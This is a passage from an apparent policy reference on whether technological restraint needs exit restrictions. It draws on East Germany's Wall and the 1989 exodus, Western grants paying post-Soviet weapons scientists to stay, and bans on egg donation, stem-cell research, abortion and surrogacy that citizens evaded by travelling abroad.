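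A government practising technological restraint would find it harder to copy East Germany's practice of letting selected opponents leave. The engineers who know most about a banned technology are likely to be among the ban's strongest opponents, and they would take their knowledge abroad. The government might accept this if the restraint were only domestic, but if it were worldwide, the government would be releasing the people it most wanted to keep.

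### Why the Wall did not produce open protest

Hirschman's original theory implied that closing the border would strengthen voice, since people who cannot leave have more reason to organise. Yet after 1953 East Germany remained quieter than Hungary, Czechoslovakia or Poland. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) sets out to explain why this quiet lasted so long and ended so suddenly.

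Some of the silence fits the original theory. Even after 1961, at least 10,000 people a year moved to West Germany, so leaving was a more realistic hope for an East German than for a Pole or a Hungarian. The government also pushed some of its loudest critics out of the country, which removed the people most capable of organising others.

Repression accounted for the rest of East Germans' silence. Soviet troops had crushed the only mass uprising, and Moscow tolerated little dissent in a state on the front line of the Cold War. East Germany also had no institution that could shelter an opposition as the Catholic Church could in Poland. Hirschman had noted in the 1980s that governments usually expand or restrict the right to leave and the right to speak out at the same time. Tietzel and Weber (1994), in *The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall*, go further and argue that the government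 could not have suppressed opposition effectively without banning emigration.

Gehlbach's model helps explain why a government that closes its border also has a motive to suppress protest. Citizens and leaders divide a benefit worth 1, which exists only if the citizens stay. If the citizens leave, they get *c* and the leaders get *l*, with *c* + *l* less than 1. If the citizens stay but are unorganised, the leaders offer them exactly *c*, just enough to keep them. If they organise, the two sides split the gain from staying equally, and the citizens get (1 + *c* − *l*)/2. Organising therefore raises the citizens' share by (1 − *c* − *l*)/2, and they organise only if this increase outweighs the burden of doing so.

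Suppose *c* is 0.4 and *l* is 0.2. Unorganised citizens get 0.4 and leave 0.6 for the leaders. Organised citizens would get 0.6, so organising leaves them better off if it uses up less than 0.2. The leaders then build a wall, which lowers *c* to 0.1.

| Hypothetical case | Citizens' share | Leaders' share |
|---|---|---|
| Open border, unorganised citizens | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Closed border, unorganised citizens | 0.10 | 0.90 |
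| Closed border, organised citizens | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Behind the wall, citizens gain from organising if the burden of doing so is below 0.35. If they do organise, the leaders are worse off than they were with an open border. The leaders gain from the wall only if they also make that burden heavy enough to prevent protest, as the East German government did for most of its existence. A democracy that closed its border to protect a ban, but kept free speech and elections, would have no such means of preventing protest by the people it kept in.

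### Flight through Hungary

Two changes abroad upset this arrangement in the late 1980s. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made clear that he would not send troops to rescue allied governments, and in May 1989 Hungary's reform-minded communists began to dismantle the fences on their border with Austria. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) traces the exodus that followed. In August, 661 East Germans fled across that border during an event called the Pan-European Picnic. On 11 September Hungary opened the border to East Germans, and within three days 15,000 of them had reached the West.

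Thousands more crowded into West German embassies in Prague, Warsaw and other capitals. The two German governments agreed to send them west on special trains that crossed East Germany. Once the news spread, the authorities there had to stop other citizens from jumping aboard. The embassies filled again within days, and more trains took another 7,600 people west.

Protest grew alongside the flight. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall*, peace prayers at a Protestant church in Leipzig had brought together activists, people who had applied to emigrate and the curious, and attendance had reached 600 by February 1988. The applicants wanted a voice mainly so that they could leave. Hirschman had found a similar strategy among slaves in Cuba, some of whom sued their masters for freedom in the 1880s instead of running away.

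From 25 September 1989, people in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays. The crowd grew from 25,000 on 2 October, when police dispersed it violently, to 70,000 a week later and 120,000 on 16 October. Two days later, Erich Honecker, the party leader since 1971, resigned. Lohmann reports that turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November.

By then about 10,000 people were leaving every day. Their departure disrupted hospitals, factories and public transport, some of which stopped working, and the army was filling in for missing workers. Bleiker cites an estimate that every 10,000 emigrants cost the economy about ten billion marks in lost work. That is about a million marks per person, so the loss must be spread over many years. On 9 November a government spokesman announced that citizens could travel abroad freely, with immediate effect, and crowds crossed the Wall that night.

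### How flight and protest fed each other

The events of 1989 contradicted the idea that exit weakens voice. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist at the University of Leipzig who followed the demonstrations closely, pointed this out in 1990. Hirschman took up the criticism in his essay, concluding that flight and protest had helped each other in 1989 after undermining each other for four decades.

Hirschman argued that the flight through Hungary showed that the state could no longer enforce its most basic rule, which made other rules look weaker too. He argued that it also forced people who were attached to their home to decide how to respond, and that as the less loyal left, the more loyal felt a growing duty to speak. Some demonstrators in Leipzig chanted "We want out", while others answered "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean "we're staying even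 though we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us".

In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff (2006) uses police reports, party records, church documents and dissidents' writings to explain how mass departures led to protest. People in a police state cannot easily tell how many of their neighbours are unhappy, and nobody wants to protest alone. The departures gave them a common event to react to at the same time. Pfaff argues that citizens of such a state need a trigger from outside the political system before they will protest in large numbers, and he compares East Germany with Czechoslovakia, China, Poland and Hungary.

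A 2003 statistical study by Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration with protest across East German localities. In Gehlbach's summary, the relation was an upside-down U. Where few people left, more emigration went with more protest, but where many left, it went with less. A simple case shows why this might happen. If two members of a church group of ten flee through Hungary, the other eight have a reason to march and enough people to organise a protest, but if eight flee, the remaining two can do very little.

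The result supports both of Hirschman's accounts, since exit can encourage voice at first and weaken it later. But it is a correlation and can't show whether emigration or protest came first. An unusually bad local government might have led some residents to emigrate and others to march, without either group influencing the other. The downward part of the curve might also reflect people who already planned to leave and saw no point in protesting. All the localities were in one country that was losing Soviet protection, so the turning point might be very different elsewhere.

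Communist governments in Poland and Hungary also gave up power in 1989, without a comparable mass flight. Gorbachev's refusal to intervene probably mattered more to the fall of the East German government than the gap in the Hungarian fence did. The flight better explains why East Germans, after being quiet for so long, rose up when they did.

### A state that could not survive an open border

Hirschman regarded East Germany's disappearance as the ultimate penalty for suppressing exit and voice for so long. One objection is that East Germany could never have stopped suppressing them and survived. Polish and Hungarian communists could allow free elections and still expect their countries to exist afterwards. But East Germany was part of a divided nation, and communism was its main reason for being a separate state. If it became a liberal democracy with open borders, its citizens would have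 little reason not to join West Germany, which was larger and richer.

Events after the Wall opened support this objection. Emigration increased even though the government conceded one demand after another. Many of the dissidents who had led the protests hoped to reform socialism in a separate East Germany, but in the free election of March 1990 the Christian Democrats, who wanted rapid unification, won the largest share of the vote, 40.9%. The GDR ceased to exist that October. Hertle and Sälter's *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze* calls the Wall one of the conditions of the state's existence.

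Ireland's heavy emigration in the late 1950s never put its existence in doubt in this way, because its citizens considered themselves a separate nation whatever their economic system. Most countries that might renounce a technology are like Ireland in this respect. If emigration became too damaging, they could repeal the ban and remain the same country. A community founded to live without a technology would be more like East Germany, because repeal would remove its reason for existing.

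The East German case supports the claim that a closed border can prolong an unpopular system for decades, at least when the government suppresses protest and a powerful ally supports it. It also suggests that reopening becomes harder with time. Suppose again that income abroad grows 2% a year faster than income at home, starting from equality. After 28 years it is about 74% higher, and people who would have left when the gap reached 50% have been waiting for about eight years. If the border then opens, everyone who has been waiting can leave in the same week, whereas an open border would have let them leave a few at a time and given the government a chance to see the numbers and change course.

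## Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay after 1991

East Germany's leaders feared losing workers and doctors. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, foreign governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would go to Iran, Iraq or North Korea and build weapons there. This worried them much more than the former Soviet states' loss of expertise. The United States, the European Union and Japan responded by paying the scientists to do civilian research at home, which makes the case a useful test of whether money can replace exit restrictions.

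### Scientists without salaries

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes that worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit for the US Congress, estimates that they employed between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists when the country collapsed, and no more precise count was available.

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. In 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself. PONARS Eurasia reports that his staff had gone unpaid for more than five months and that he could no longer bear being unable to help them.

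Biological weapons are the part of this case closest to technological restraint. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Moscow had run a vast secret biological weapons programme in breach of a 1972 treaty. President Boris Yeltsin admitted this in April 1992 and ordered officials to dismantle the programme. The scientists who designed Russia's nuclear weapons lost their income even though Russia kept those weapons and did not ban their work.

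### The centre in Moscow

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister centre in Kiev followed a year later.

To get a grant, a team of scientists proposed a civilian project, such as a cancer drug or a safer reactor. Their own government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. The foreign governments then decided which projects to pay for. American reviewers judged the science, looked for conflicts with US policy, and asked whether the work could help anyone build a weapon. They turned down a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They usually required former senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of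 the team. Money was short, and for one meeting in March 2001 the State Department funded only 31 of the 92 proposals that met its criteria.

The centre paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. Institutes received money for overheads, capped at 10% of a project's cost. Around 2000, a senior scientist earned $20–22 a day tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. The centre's staff checked timesheets, inspected the work and interviewed participants in private. The United States also paid for scientists to attend international conferences.

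The ISTC later reported that more than $868 million had gone to projects that employed over 75,000 scientists. That is about $11,600 per person over the life of the programme, including equipment and overheads. Most of the scientists worked on the projects part-time. GAO found that of the 6,544 senior scientists who worked on American-funded projects in 2000, nearly half did so for 50 days or fewer, and only 207 for 200 days or more.

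### What scientists said they would do

The best evidence on whether the money changed anyone's mind comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes by Deborah Ball, a security analyst at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. They reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state (North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq).

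Half of the respondents had received a Western grant. According to the Wilson Center, 12% of them would consider such a move, compared with 25% of the others. If the grants caused the whole difference, they changed the minds of about one recipient in eight. At $11,600 per person, the grants would have cost roughly $90,000 for each scientist who stopped considering a move, and much more for each departure prevented, since most people who consider moving abroad never go.

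However, the grants may not have caused all of the difference. A physicist who spoke English and had published with Americans was more likely to win a Western grant, and probably also more likely to prefer a job in the United States to one in North Korea. The 25% figure combines people who applied and were turned down with people who never applied, although the first group would make a fairer comparison. Western money also came from many donors, so the result does not isolate the effect of the ISTC. The financier George Soros alone gave more than $130 million to science in the region between 1993 and 1996, according to *Science in the New Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

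A conference paper from the same survey, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2005), adds that Russian grants did not affect scientists' willingness to go, which suggests that income was not all that mattered. Western grants also brought foreign colleagues and a sense that someone valued the work. *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (National Research Council, 1996), based on visits to 13 institutes, similarly concluded that international recognition eased the demoralisation that might lead a scientist to accept a hostile government's offer.

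The survey's main weakness is that it measured stated intentions. Scientists who said they would consider a job in Iran might never have taken one, and those seriously planning to go might well have hidden it from an interviewer. The survey also missed many of the people who mattered most, because the atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. The State Department paid for the study and had an interest in a favourable answer, because it ran the American side of the ISTC.

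### How many actually left

Nobody published a reliable count of the weapons scientists who went to work for hostile states, but the available evidence suggests that few did. Issues in Science and Technology cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the main civilian cover for the biological programme, had emigrated by 1999, to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. That was roughly 3% of the 9,000 or so scientists and engineers Biopreparat had employed. In 1998 the New York Times interviewed Russian scientists who knew of at least five colleagues who had recently taken jobs in Iran. Even five experts could greatly help a weapons programme, but the known departures were far smaller than the exodus Western officials had predicted.

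Far more people left weapons work for other jobs in Russia than left the country. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russian cities, while few weapons scientists had sold secrets. Others were willing to go abroad but could not find an employer. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, recalled in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 and received no reply.

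Scientists could also pass on weapons knowledge without emigrating. Foreign agents approached scientists in Russia for designs and information, and an expert could advise a foreign project by email. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argued that the danger had shifted towards Russian institutes training foreign specialists. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A ban on leaving would not have prevented any of this. Grants at least reduced the financial need that made such deals tempting, with or without travel.

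### Did the grants preserve what they were meant to disperse?

Critics in Congress objected that Western money might keep Russian weapons teams together. A society that renounces a technology would normally welcome its specialists moving into other work, and a grant that lets them stay at their old institute slows that move. American reviewers considered this risk when they chose projects. But the grant agreements did not forbid scientists to continue weapons work for their institutes, and the centre's auditors had no right to check what they did with the rest of their time. The National Research Council found no evidence that ISTC money paid for military work, but a grant that covered half of a scientist's time could free the institute's own money for weapons.

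Supporters replied that Russia would study dangerous pathogens anyway, and that joint projects let foreigners see inside formerly secret laboratories. That was a good reason to fund the institutes that took part. But four biological institutes under the Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, so the projects did not reach their scientists.

For a society practising restraint, the objection is more serious. Intact teams could resume the banned work quickly after a change of government, and would have a reason to campaign for one. Paying specialists to move into other fields would avoid this, but is difficult. In the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, the political scientist Sharon Weiner describes how American programmes set out to create permanent civilian jobs and gradually settled for short research contracts, which were easier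 to arrange and count. The programmes could report tens of thousands of scientists "engaged", but created at most a few thousand jobs.

### Paying people who would have stayed

Alessi and Lehman, in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998), credited the ISTC with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home. They could show that the scientists had stayed, but it is much harder to show that the grants were the reason. In Ball and Gerber's survey, about three-quarters of the scientists without Western grants would not even consider working in a rogue state. If recipients would have felt the same without their grants, most of the money went to people who were unlikely to leave for one.

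Weiner thinks the programmes made this worse by choosing the wrong people. Older experts had lost the most and had the fewest prospects in a market economy, but the short research contracts attracted younger ones, who expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex anyway. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found similar problems in a separate programme run by the US Energy Department. Of the 6,453 people paid on the 97 projects that auditors could check, 54% claimed no weapons experience, and 972 were born in 1970 or later. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists, some of whom might otherwise have emigrated to the West. This helped Russia limit its brain drain but did little to prevent the transfer of weapons expertise, which was the programme's purpose.

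Some waste of this kind is unavoidable because a government cannot tell who is about to leave. If it pays only those who threaten to go, everyone has a reason to make the threat. Some East Germans did so before the Berlin Wall was built. Paying everyone with the relevant knowledge removes that incentive, but it costs more and gives younger people a reason to acquire the knowledge.

### The border was not fully open

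Russia relied on travel restrictions as well as payment. Under a 1996 law, the authorities could deny foreign travel for five years, and in some cases ten, to people who had known important state secrets (a later section covers the court rulings on such bans). Many nuclear weapons scientists also lived in closed cities, which outsiders needed permission to enter. Nobody can say how many of these scientists stayed because of the grants rather than because they could not get a passport.

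Most scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and they generally put Russia's interests above their own. A narrow restriction on leaving may therefore provoke less opposition than East Germany's general one did, at least among people who share its purpose. Researchers who opposed a ban on their own field would accept such a restriction less readily.

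### Why a modest payment went so far

The grants came nowhere near matching the best offers from abroad.

| Income in the late 1990s | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Typical salary of a Russian biological weapons scientist, often unpaid | about 100 |
| ISTC grant | 400–700 |
| Reported Iranian offers | up to 5,000 |

The best Iranian offer was about 50 times a normal salary and 7 to 13 times what a grant paid. Most scientists who received such offers turned them down. The thresholds of 1.5 and 2.0 in this reference's first section would be far too low for a move to Tehran. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, few Russians wanted to leave their friends and families for an alien culture, even for more money. A grant only had to make staying bearable for people who already preferred to stay.

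Matching the best offers, at $60,000 a year each, would have cost $1.8 billion a year even for 30,000 senior scientists, the lowest estimate of their number. The ISTC spent about $50 million a year on projects. However, the sponsors would not have needed to match the offer for everyone, because Iran was not trying to hire 30,000 people.

Paying specialists to stay is most affordable when few people have the knowledge. Paying 500 specialists $200,000 each would cost a country $100 million a year. But the group can be larger than it first appears. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) argued that the risk in the former Soviet Union extended to technicians, retired staff and key administrators.

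The competing employer matters at least as much. Iran and North Korea were poor alternatives to Russia for most scientists, even when they paid well. A society that gives up a profitable technology would be competing with rich, free countries. The National Research Council thought that scientists with grants were less likely to emigrate, "except, perhaps, to Europe or the United States". The sponsors could accept that exception because the scientists would be moving to the sponsors' own countries. If a society wanted to stop a technology worldwide, it could not accept losing scientists to those countries while they were developing it. Proposals to fund other work for AI researchers would be especially expensive because the researchers' outside offers are so high.

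Russia also had rich sponsors, who paid because they feared what its scientists might do elsewhere. If a society restrains a technology alone, rich countries might recruit its specialists instead of helping to keep them at home. The society would then have to use its own taxes to pay them to stay, and voters may resent high salaries that are justified mainly by the harm these specialists could do abroad.

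The payments need not last forever. Russia announced in August 2010 that it would leave the ISTC, and later set 2015 as the date. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* says Russian officials complained about the centre's tax-free status and suspected espionage. They also considered the work finished, because funding for science had recovered and most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died. The other members renewed the agreement in 2015 with a wider mission. A society that stopped training people in a technology it had renounced could expect its payments to shrink over a working lifetime, provided that foreign employers did not raise their offers faster than its specialists retired.

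## Medical techniques banned at home and available abroad

Many democracies ban a medical technique but let their citizens travel to a neighbouring country that allows it. Germany banned egg donation in 1991, Italy banned surrogacy in 2004, and Ireland banned almost all abortions until 2018. All three kept their borders open, although an Irish court once tried to stop a girl from travelling abroad for an abortion. These cases are the strongest evidence against the claim that lasting restraint requires exit restrictions, because the bans lasted for decades in rich countries with permissive neighbours.

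Unlike the emigrants in the earlier cases, patients usually go abroad for a few days and return to the same homes and jobs, so their country loses almost nothing by their absence. Researchers who want to practise a banned technique, however, may have to leave for good.

### Patients who travel for fertility treatment

*Cross Border Reproductive Care in Six European Countries* (2010), by Françoise Shenfield and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to count patients who travel abroad for fertility treatment. Over one month, 46 clinics in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland collected 1,230 questionnaires from patients from abroad. Nearly a third of the patients lived in Italy, and about another third lived in Germany, the Netherlands or France.

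Patients from several countries travelled most often because of the law at home. About 80% of German patients gave this reason, as did 72% of Norwegians, 71% of Italians and 65% of the French. British patients more often complained that treatment at home was hard to get. Shenfield and colleagues estimated that 11,000 to 14,000 patients in Europe crossed a border each year, for a total of 24,000 to 30,000 treatment cycles. They called this a cautious extrapolation. The estimate was uncertain because nobody knew what share of all foreign patients the 46 clinics in the study treated.

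Newer figures come from *ART in Europe, 2017*, *ART in Europe, 2018* and *ART in Europe, 2019*, yearly reports by the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), a professional body. They cover in vitro fertilisation and similar treatments but leave out several thousand simpler inseminations with donated sperm.

| Year | Countries reporting | Cross-border cycles |
|---|---|---|
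| 2017 | 8 | 16,733 |
| 2018 | 12 | 21,792 |
| 2019 | 13 | 33,003 |

Different countries reported each year, so the numbers can't be used to identify a trend. The Czech Republic, a popular destination, appears only in 2019, and Belgium is missing from all three years. Over half of the 2019 cycles used donated eggs.

Patients' reasons, or at least the mix of patients, had also changed. In 2019, 43% said they wanted cheaper treatment and 30% complained of poor quality at home, while only 13.8% said the treatment was illegal there. If the 13.8% share held for every cycle in the table, bans accounted for about 4,600 of them. Much of this travel would therefore continue even if every country repealed its bans.

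Germany has banned egg donation since 1991, and for most of that time couples have flown to Spain and the Czech Republic for the procedure. In 2024 a commission appointed by the German government concluded that parliament could legalise egg donation.

### The X case

Ireland went further than Germany and tried for a few weeks in 1992 to stop a girl from leaving the country. Its voters had amended the constitution in 1983 to protect the right to life of the unborn. In December 1991 a 14-year-old girl, known in court as X, became pregnant after a family friend raped her. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, her parents reported the rape to the police and planned an abortion in England. They asked whether a test on the fetus could help prove who the father was. The question reached the attorney general through official channels, who obtained a temporary court order against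 the abortion.

Coulter's *X case defined State law on abortion* reports that the girl and her parents were already in England when they heard about the order. They obeyed it and came home. On 17 February the High Court barred her from leaving Ireland for nine months. The *Irish Times* printed a cartoon of a girl with a teddy bear inside a ring of barbed wire. Its caption, quoted in Irish Legal News' *Irish Legal Heritage*, referred to internment "for 14-year-old girls".

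The Supreme Court of Ireland reversed the decision within weeks because the girl was suicidal. In *A.G. v. X* (1992), four of the five judges held that the constitution allowed an abortion when the pregnancy put the woman's life at real and substantial risk. Two judges thought that the state could not stop her from leaving, whatever her purpose, but the chief justice and two others thought that the right to life of the unborn came before the right to travel. Irish Legal News wrongly attributes the first view to the majority.

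As a result, the only women free to travel for an abortion were those whose lives were in danger, who could now legally have one in Ireland. A court could forbid any other woman to travel, even though she could not legally have the abortion at home.

In November 1992, about 62% of Irish voters approved an amendment stating that the constitution's protection of the unborn did not limit freedom to travel to another country. About 60% approved another that allowed information about foreign clinics. On the same day, voters refused to narrow the exception to the abortion ban that the Supreme Court had found. The ban stayed in the constitution, but the state could no longer use it to stop women from travelling abroad for an abortion.

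Officials were slow to accept this. In 1992 an anti-abortion group won a court order that stopped student unions from distributing the addresses of British clinics, and the Supreme Court lifted it only five years later, Times Higher Education reported. In 2007 the health service asked the police to stop a 17-year-old in its care, whose fetus could not survive, from leaving the country. The High Court ruled that she could go.

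### How the Irish ban ended

In 2001, the peak year, 6,673 women who gave Irish addresses had abortions in England and Wales. By 2018 the number had fallen to 2,879. Better contraception and abortion pills each explain part of the fall. Between 2010 and 2015, more than 5,600 women in Ireland and Northern Ireland asked the online service Women on Web for pills by post. A ban can last a long time while people travel to clinics abroad, but it is harder to maintain when they can get the technique by post.

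The campaign to repeal Ireland's abortion ban grew mostly out of cases that travel had not solved. In 2012 Savita Halappanavar died of sepsis in a Galway hospital that had refused to end her pregnancy while she was miscarrying. She was too ill to fly. Asylum seekers often lacked the papers to leave and return. Couples who had gone to Liverpool after learning that their baby would die began to describe the journey in public, and many voters thought it cruel to make them go. In May 2018 Ireland repealed the ban by 66.4% to 33.6%, almost the same majority that had adopted it in 1983.

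Thousands of Irish emigrants flew home to vote on abortion law. This fits badly with Hirschman's idea that people who leave a country no longer push for change there, although most of these emigrants had left for work and not because of the law.

### German scientists and research abroad

Bans on research put more pressure on the people they affect, because a scientist cannot do a career's worth of research on a short trip abroad. Germany's rules on embryonic stem cells are an example. These cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any tissue in the body, and collecting them normally destroys the embryo.

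The Embryo Protection Act, in force since 1991, made it a crime to derive embryonic stem cells in Germany but did not clearly cover cells that others had derived abroad. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle asked the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, to support a project with imported cells. Taupitz, in *The German Stem Cell Act*, describes the long dispute that followed over whether this was legal or ethical. Parliament reached a compromise in 2002 with the Stem Cell Act, which banned the import and use of embryonic stem cells but allowed licences for cell lines derived abroad before 1 January 2002.

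The date mattered because lawmakers did not want German demand to cause the destruction of an embryo anywhere, and buying cells that already existed could not do so. German restraint was thus mainly domestic, though lawmakers also wanted to avoid complicity in what happened elsewhere.

Under German criminal law, someone who helps from Germany with an act abroad can be guilty even if the act is legal where it happens. Stafford's *Stem cell collaboration illegal* reported that a researcher in Germany risked prosecution just for advising a foreign team on new stem cell lines, and that leaving the country might be the only legal option for anyone who wanted to produce such lines. Stafford's *Germany drafts stem cell plan* adds that a study for the DFG contained the same warning to scientists.

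Leaving Germany did not always remove the legal risk either. Another legal opinion for the DFG, described in The Scientist's *DFG seeks to clarify stem cell rules*, advised caution to German researchers abroad who still held a professorship at home. Professors in Germany are usually public officials, and parts of the criminal code apply to officials when they travel on duty. A scientist on sabbatical in Britain might therefore have been at risk of prosecution. Resigning and emigrating removed that risk, so the law gave researchers a reason to leave permanently.

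Scientists and companies complained, and the biotechnology industry association BIO Deutschland asked parliament in its statement *Stem Cells* (2008) to say unequivocally that the Stem Cell Act applied only in Germany. Parliament largely agreed in April 2008. The amended act covers only cells that are physically in Germany, which removed the risk for people using newer lines in foreign laboratories. The Embryo Protection Act did not change, so it remained risky for people in Germany to help derive new lines abroad.

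Parliament also moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007. The old date had restricted German laboratories to about 40 ageing lines, as Stafford reported in *Germany liberalises law on stem cell research* (2008). According to The Scientist's *Germany eases stem cell law*, the vote was 346 to 228, and members rejected both a complete ban on the research and dropping the cut-off.

Moving the cutoff date weakened the argument for having one, because foreign laboratories may expect parliament to move it again and derive new stem cell lines with future German customers in mind. Lawmakers accepted that risk to keep German scientists competitive. Germany responded to more attractive conditions abroad by loosening the restraint a little, but left its basic ban in place.

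### American stem-cell scientists after 2001

The best data on how researchers respond to restrictions come from the United States, although the policy there was much milder than a ban. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to existing lines. Scientists could still work on newer lines with private or state money. Many people expected scientists to leave the country, partly because Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist, announced that summer that he was leaving California for Britain. He had decided to go before Bush announced the policy, and blamed political uncertainty.

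Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed 365 American stem-cell scientists in 2005 and compared them with 1,029 biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. Levine (2006) reports in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* that 34% of the heads of stem-cell laboratories expected to leave their institution within three to four years, versus 21% of the others. Those in states with restrictive laws rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale.

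Job offers showed a larger difference. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), a blog post with long extracts from another of Levine's articles, reports that heads of stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as their counterparts to have received an offer from abroad in the past year. This figure doesn't show how many of them moved, and employers may have made the offers simply because the field was new and fashionable.

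Most of the job offers that mattered probably came from within the country. California's voters had approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, and the state accounted for 34% of job offers to stem-cell scientists, compared with 11% of offers to other researchers. It was the first choice of 57% of the scientists who used human embryonic stem cells or expected to. Even so, when Levine asked laboratory heads for the single most important factor in a move, 37% named good collaborators and only 15% named state funding. Levine's *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012) again found that permissive policies predicted where scientists wanted to work.

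Publication records show that researchers on human embryonic stem cells became somewhat more likely to move abroad in 2003, but the rise was within the margin of error and soon disappeared. Among those who changed cities, the chance of choosing California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006. Levine also found, in *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, that China appealed largely to members of the Chinese diaspora.

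After 2001, the United States produced roughly 35–40% less research on human embryonic stem cells than it probably would have without the limits. Since few scientists left the country, most of that loss must have come from those who stayed and did less of this work. A society that wants restraint would hope for this outcome, in which biologists stay but work on something else.

The American case cannot show that a full ban would have the same result, because scientists who objected to the limits could find other money without leaving the country. California provided funding that they would otherwise have had to seek in Britain. The limits also lasted less than eight years, until President Barack Obama lifted them in March 2009.

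### Italy's law on surrogacy abroad

Italy has tried to stop its citizens from using surrogacy abroad while keeping its border open. In surrogacy, a woman carries a child for other people to raise. Italy made it a crime at home in 2004, punishable by three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. Couples went to the United States, Canada, Greece or Ukraine, where it was legal, and returned with a baby.

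Italy's Law 169 of November 2024 lets prosecutors charge any Italian citizen directly for surrogacy abroad, which previously required a request from the justice minister. Verfassungsblog (2024) explains that the law contains no new offence and no heavier penalty. The Consulate General of Italy in Houston's *Surrogacy* warns that Italians can be prosecuted even where the practice is legal. The law covers only Italians, although its supporters call surrogacy a "universal crime", so a French or American couple can still hire the same surrogate.

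Enforcing the law depends on couples wanting to return to Italy. Those who return with a child born abroad usually ask an Italian registrar to copy the foreign birth certificate into Italian records, which the child needs to establish its rights to care and schooling. According to BioNews' *Italy faces backlash over surrogacy and LGBTQ families*, local authorities before 2024 usually recognised at least the genetic father, and the other parent could apply to adopt. The same paperwork can now alert officials to a crime. If the couple stayed abroad, Italy would have to request their extradition, which most countries refuse when the act is legal under their own law.

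Associazione Luca Coscioni, a group that campaigns for reproductive rights, makes a related objection in its *Universal Crime of Surrogacy Statement* (2024). It argues that a state should not punish people for something that was legal where they did it. Prosperi (2026), in *Open Reflections Starting From the New Regulation on Surrogacy*, defends the law as compatible with the Italian constitution and argues that it protects vulnerable women from exploitation and children from becoming goods. If that is the law's purpose, it matters little where the surrogate lives, and a law that applied only within Italy would miss most of the harm.

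Two court rulings since then have concerned legal parenthood rather than criminal punishment. In 2025 the Constitutional Court decided that two women who had used assisted reproduction abroad must both be recognised as mothers, although Italian clinics may not offer such treatment to female couples. JURIST's *Italy constitutional court affirms parental rights of same-sex mothers* notes that the decision did not cover surrogacy. JURIST's *Italy dispatch* reported in May 2026 that an appeal court in Bari had recognised three legal parents for one child after finding that the family had made no surrogacy agreement. Because of that finding, the new law did not apply.

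Neither ruling shows how many couples the threat of prosecution has deterred. But the decision on the two mothers shows a limit on any such obligation. By the time a court hears the case there is a child, and judges are reluctant to penalize the child for what the parents did.

### Does travel protect a ban or empty it?

The bioethicist Guido Pennings described travelling abroad for banned treatments as a safety valve. People who strongly want a treatment can get it elsewhere, so they have less reason to fight the ban at home, and a divided society can keep a law that most of its members support. On the opposing view, such travel means the ban is only for show, because the treatments still happen in another country at a higher price, and the politicians who forbade them can look principled without facing any consequences.

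Irish figures allow a rough test of whether a ban has any effect when people can travel abroad. In 2018, the last year of the ban, 2,879 women travelled to England and Wales for abortions. In 2019, the first year of legal services, 375 women travelled there and doctors in Ireland reported 6,666 abortions. Abortion pills sent by post account for part of the gap of more than 4,000, but nobody knows how much. If they don't account for all of it, the ban was still preventing some abortions in its last year, mainly among women who lacked money, papers or time.

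The claim that travel relieves pressure is harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Irish women had been unable to travel to England. The claim is consistent with the ban's survival for 26 years after the vote on travel, and with the long public silence of the women who went. Leaving was difficult but possible for Irish women, which is the position Schoppa considered weakest. The X case also fits the claim, since barring one girl from leaving did more political damage to the ban in a month than thousands of quiet journeys had done in the previous nine years.

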